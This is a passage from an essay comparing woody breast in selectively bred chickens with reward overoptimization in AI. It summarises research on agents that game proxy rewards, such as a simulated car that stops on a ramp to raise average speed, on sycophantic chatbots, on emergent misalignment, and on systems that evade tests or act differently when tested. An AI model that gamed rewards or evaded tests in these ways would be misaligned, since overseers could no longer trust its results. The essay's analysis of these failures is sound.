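| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | -0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Going from 10 answers to 100 replaced the right answer with nonsense that the proxy scored much higher. The last row doesn't follow the pattern, because single questions are noisier than the average over many. In that row, the gold model also scored a pothole above a sponge, so the standard in this experiment was itself a flawed proxy. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out the gap between the labels and what people want.

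They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, since the usual regressional error would only have slowed the rise. For instance, if longer answers are better in the training examples, a reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher well past the point where length helps.

The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data on up to 1,000 answers, and it still fit when they tested it on up to 60,000. No one made a comparable forecast for chicken muscle. The researchers could make theirs because the gold score was available at every step, including before anything went wrong.

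Larger proxies and more data both delayed or reduced the fall. The researchers calculated that retraining the reward model on fresh judgements should also help. Covering the same total distance in k rounds, with a new reward model each time, should raise the final gold score by βd log k. This assumes that the constants stay the same from round to round, which nobody had checked. Breeders do something similar when they add traits to their goals, although they usually wait until a problem has appeared.

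Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on people's choices, but this does not remove the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits these methods. The study used GPT-4's judgements in place of human ones.

### Agents that changed abruptly

The decline was smooth in the reward model experiments, but Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that it can also be sudden. They trained agents in four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin treatment and an Atari game. They used nine proxy rewards that each differed from the true goal, and compared agents of very different sizes.

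More capable agents did worse on the true goal under five of the nine proxies. In four of those five, once the agents reached a certain size, their behaviour changed and the true reward dropped sharply. The remaining four proxies did no such harm, so a flawed target does not always lead to a bad result.

In one traffic simulation, an agent controlled a car that was trying to join a busy highway. The goal was to keep journeys short, but the agent was rewarded for the average speed of all the cars. Small agents merged, which slowed the other drivers a little, but larger ones stopped on the ramp and never merged.

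A merging car can improve the score, the average speed of all the cars, by stopping on the ramp, even though its driver never gets home. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway at 30 metres per second. If the merging car slows everyone to 28 and travels at 28 itself, the average is 28. If it stops on the ramp instead, the average is 20 × 30/21, or about 28.6.

Pan and colleagues also checked whether their proxies were poor, and found that most were strongly and positively correlated with the true reward, even in agents that had learned to exploit them. A genetic correlation from one population can mislead breeders in a similar way.

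Woody breast may have seemed sudden only because a steady rise in susceptibility crossed a threshold. If so, measuring hidden damage could have given a warning. The large traffic agents, by contrast, switched to a different strategy. Smaller agents did not stop on the ramp even to a small degree, so there may have been no mild form of the problem to measure.

Pan and colleagues tried to detect harmful agents automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted one. Every detector they tested scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score about 50%.

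### What newer work adds

Recent research has made the reward model result more precise. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and asked how far developers can safely optimise with a given amount of data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with up to 4 billion, and as many as 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly in proportion to:

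√min(log M, K)

M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million doubles log M, so would raise the achievable gain by only about 41%, even if the developer also optimised harder. Collecting more human judgements therefore helps, but it quickly becomes an expensive way to make it safe to optimise a proxy hard.

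Aouad and colleagues found that the whole process behaves much like picking the best of many normally distributed candidates using noisy comparisons. A breeder choosing among birds does nearly the same thing, so the analogy with breeding is close for this part of training. The result comes from an experiment with reward models, so we can't infer from it how often deployed systems exploit their rewards.

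The essay on dogs and selective breeding offers examples from deployed models rather than measurements. It describes chatbots that validate a distressed user's delusions, and attributes this to the training objective of making models enjoyable to use. This resembles selecting chickens for yield, because people do want pleasant chatbots and the trouble comes from what the objective leaves out.

The essay also mentions emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. The closest equivalent in breeding is a correlated response, where selecting for one trait changes another. But geneticists can roughly estimate in advance how strongly two traits are linked, and they know which organ to examine. Developers may not know which of a model's many behaviours to check. The essay lists inoculation prompting as one countermeasure.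 Developers tell the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable in that setting, so that it is less likely to carry over to others.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to worry about strict testing. In its model, people penalise AI systems that seem misaligned, and the systems that do best become more common. Penalties that are too weak achieve little, and very heavy ones backfire because tests sometimes mistake a well-behaved system for a bad one, while a system that only appears aligned or evades the tests avoids the penalty. Actually behaving well is the most successful strategy only when penalties are between these extremes. This result comes from a mathematical model rather than observations of real systems, and no similar result could apply to chicken fillets.

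### Where the comparison breaks down

A fall in woody breast scores is fairly good evidence that there is less woody breast, because a fillet is equally hard whether or not a breeder is squeezing it. An AI system, however, can learn what its testers look for, and a capable one might behave differently when it recognises a test. Fewer bad results could then mean that the system has improved or that it has become better at passing tests. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, but warned that their curves might not hold for systems that could manipulate the proxy.

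Woody breast is also easy to find once someone checks for it, because every fillet passes through a processing plant, where a worker can feel a severe case in seconds. The equivalent in AI might be a subtle error in a long piece of work, and the person who requested the work may be unable to recognise the error. Pan and colleagues note that in some applications people would observe the true reward only occasionally, or never.

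AI failures are easier to correct than breeding failures in some ways and harder in others. A breeding company needs about four years to get a correction to farms, and it can't easily restore a population it has changed. An AI developer can keep every earlier version of a model and return to one within hours. But a flawed model can reach many users in days, and withdrawing it doesn't undo what it has done or recall copies that other people have downloaded. Farmers lost money on woody breast for years, but the problem could still be fixed, which might not be true of the worst failures people fear from AI.

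Perhaps the most important difference is that hard fillets cost breeders' customers money, which gave breeders a reason to act. Many harms that affect only the birds have lasted far longer, which suggests how much that incentive matters. The researcher who replied to Yudkowsky expects that companies will be able to build valuable AI products without solving the problem of aligning them, so commercial pressure alone may not lead to a solution in time.

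In other ways, developers have the advantage. Training adjusts a network after each batch of examples, whereas a breeder has to wait for the next generation and hope it contains useful variation. A developer can also run the same model through thousands of situations, which a breeder can't do with a chicken because each bird can be raised only once.

### What the case can and can't teach

Developers should test their systems under the conditions in which people will use them. Woody breast was rare in many pedigree birds and common in heavier commercial ones. For AI, the equivalent of a heavier bird might be a longer task, access to real tools, or many copies working together. Setting aside data for testing isn't enough if it comes from the same source as the training data. NCCC170's *Goodhardt's law and plant breeding* (2025), a talk for agricultural statisticians, warns that such tests can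 make DNA-based predictions in crops look much better than they are.

They should also measure how close a system is to failing, since counting failures reveals little when failures are rare. If a system completes 1,000 test tasks without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures a day if it handles a million tasks daily. More informative measures might include how many attempts a tester needs to provoke bad behaviour, or how far a reward model's scores drift from careful human judgements as training continues. Breeders could have used damaged muscle fibres as a similar measure.

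These measures stop being independent if developers train against them. Pan and colleagues point out that training an agent to satisfy a detector also pushes it to fool the detector, so developers have good reason to keep some measures out of training. Breeders need this precaution less, though they too could select birds that merely feel softer.

A general warning is a good reason to monitor something, even without a date or probability. The researchers who worried about fast-growing muscle in the 1990s could not have told a breeder when fillets would turn hard, and the problems predicted in several similar warnings did not occur. Stopping selection in response to such warnings would have been expensive. Breeders could have examined some heavy birds each year at little cost, which would have helped show which warnings to take seriously.

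We can't infer from woody breast how likely AI is to fail late in optimisation, because a single case picked for having gone wrong doesn't show how often long optimisation ends badly. We also can't infer when such a failure would come, because the point at which a muscle outgrows its blood supply has no known counterpart in a neural network.

Woody breast is not evidence that AI systems will deceive anyone, because the chickens weren't trying to pass a test. But it shouldn't reassure us either. The industry noticed the defect, survived it and apparently began to reduce it because the damage was visible, limited and costly to people who could demand a change, and an AI failure might not meet those conditions.
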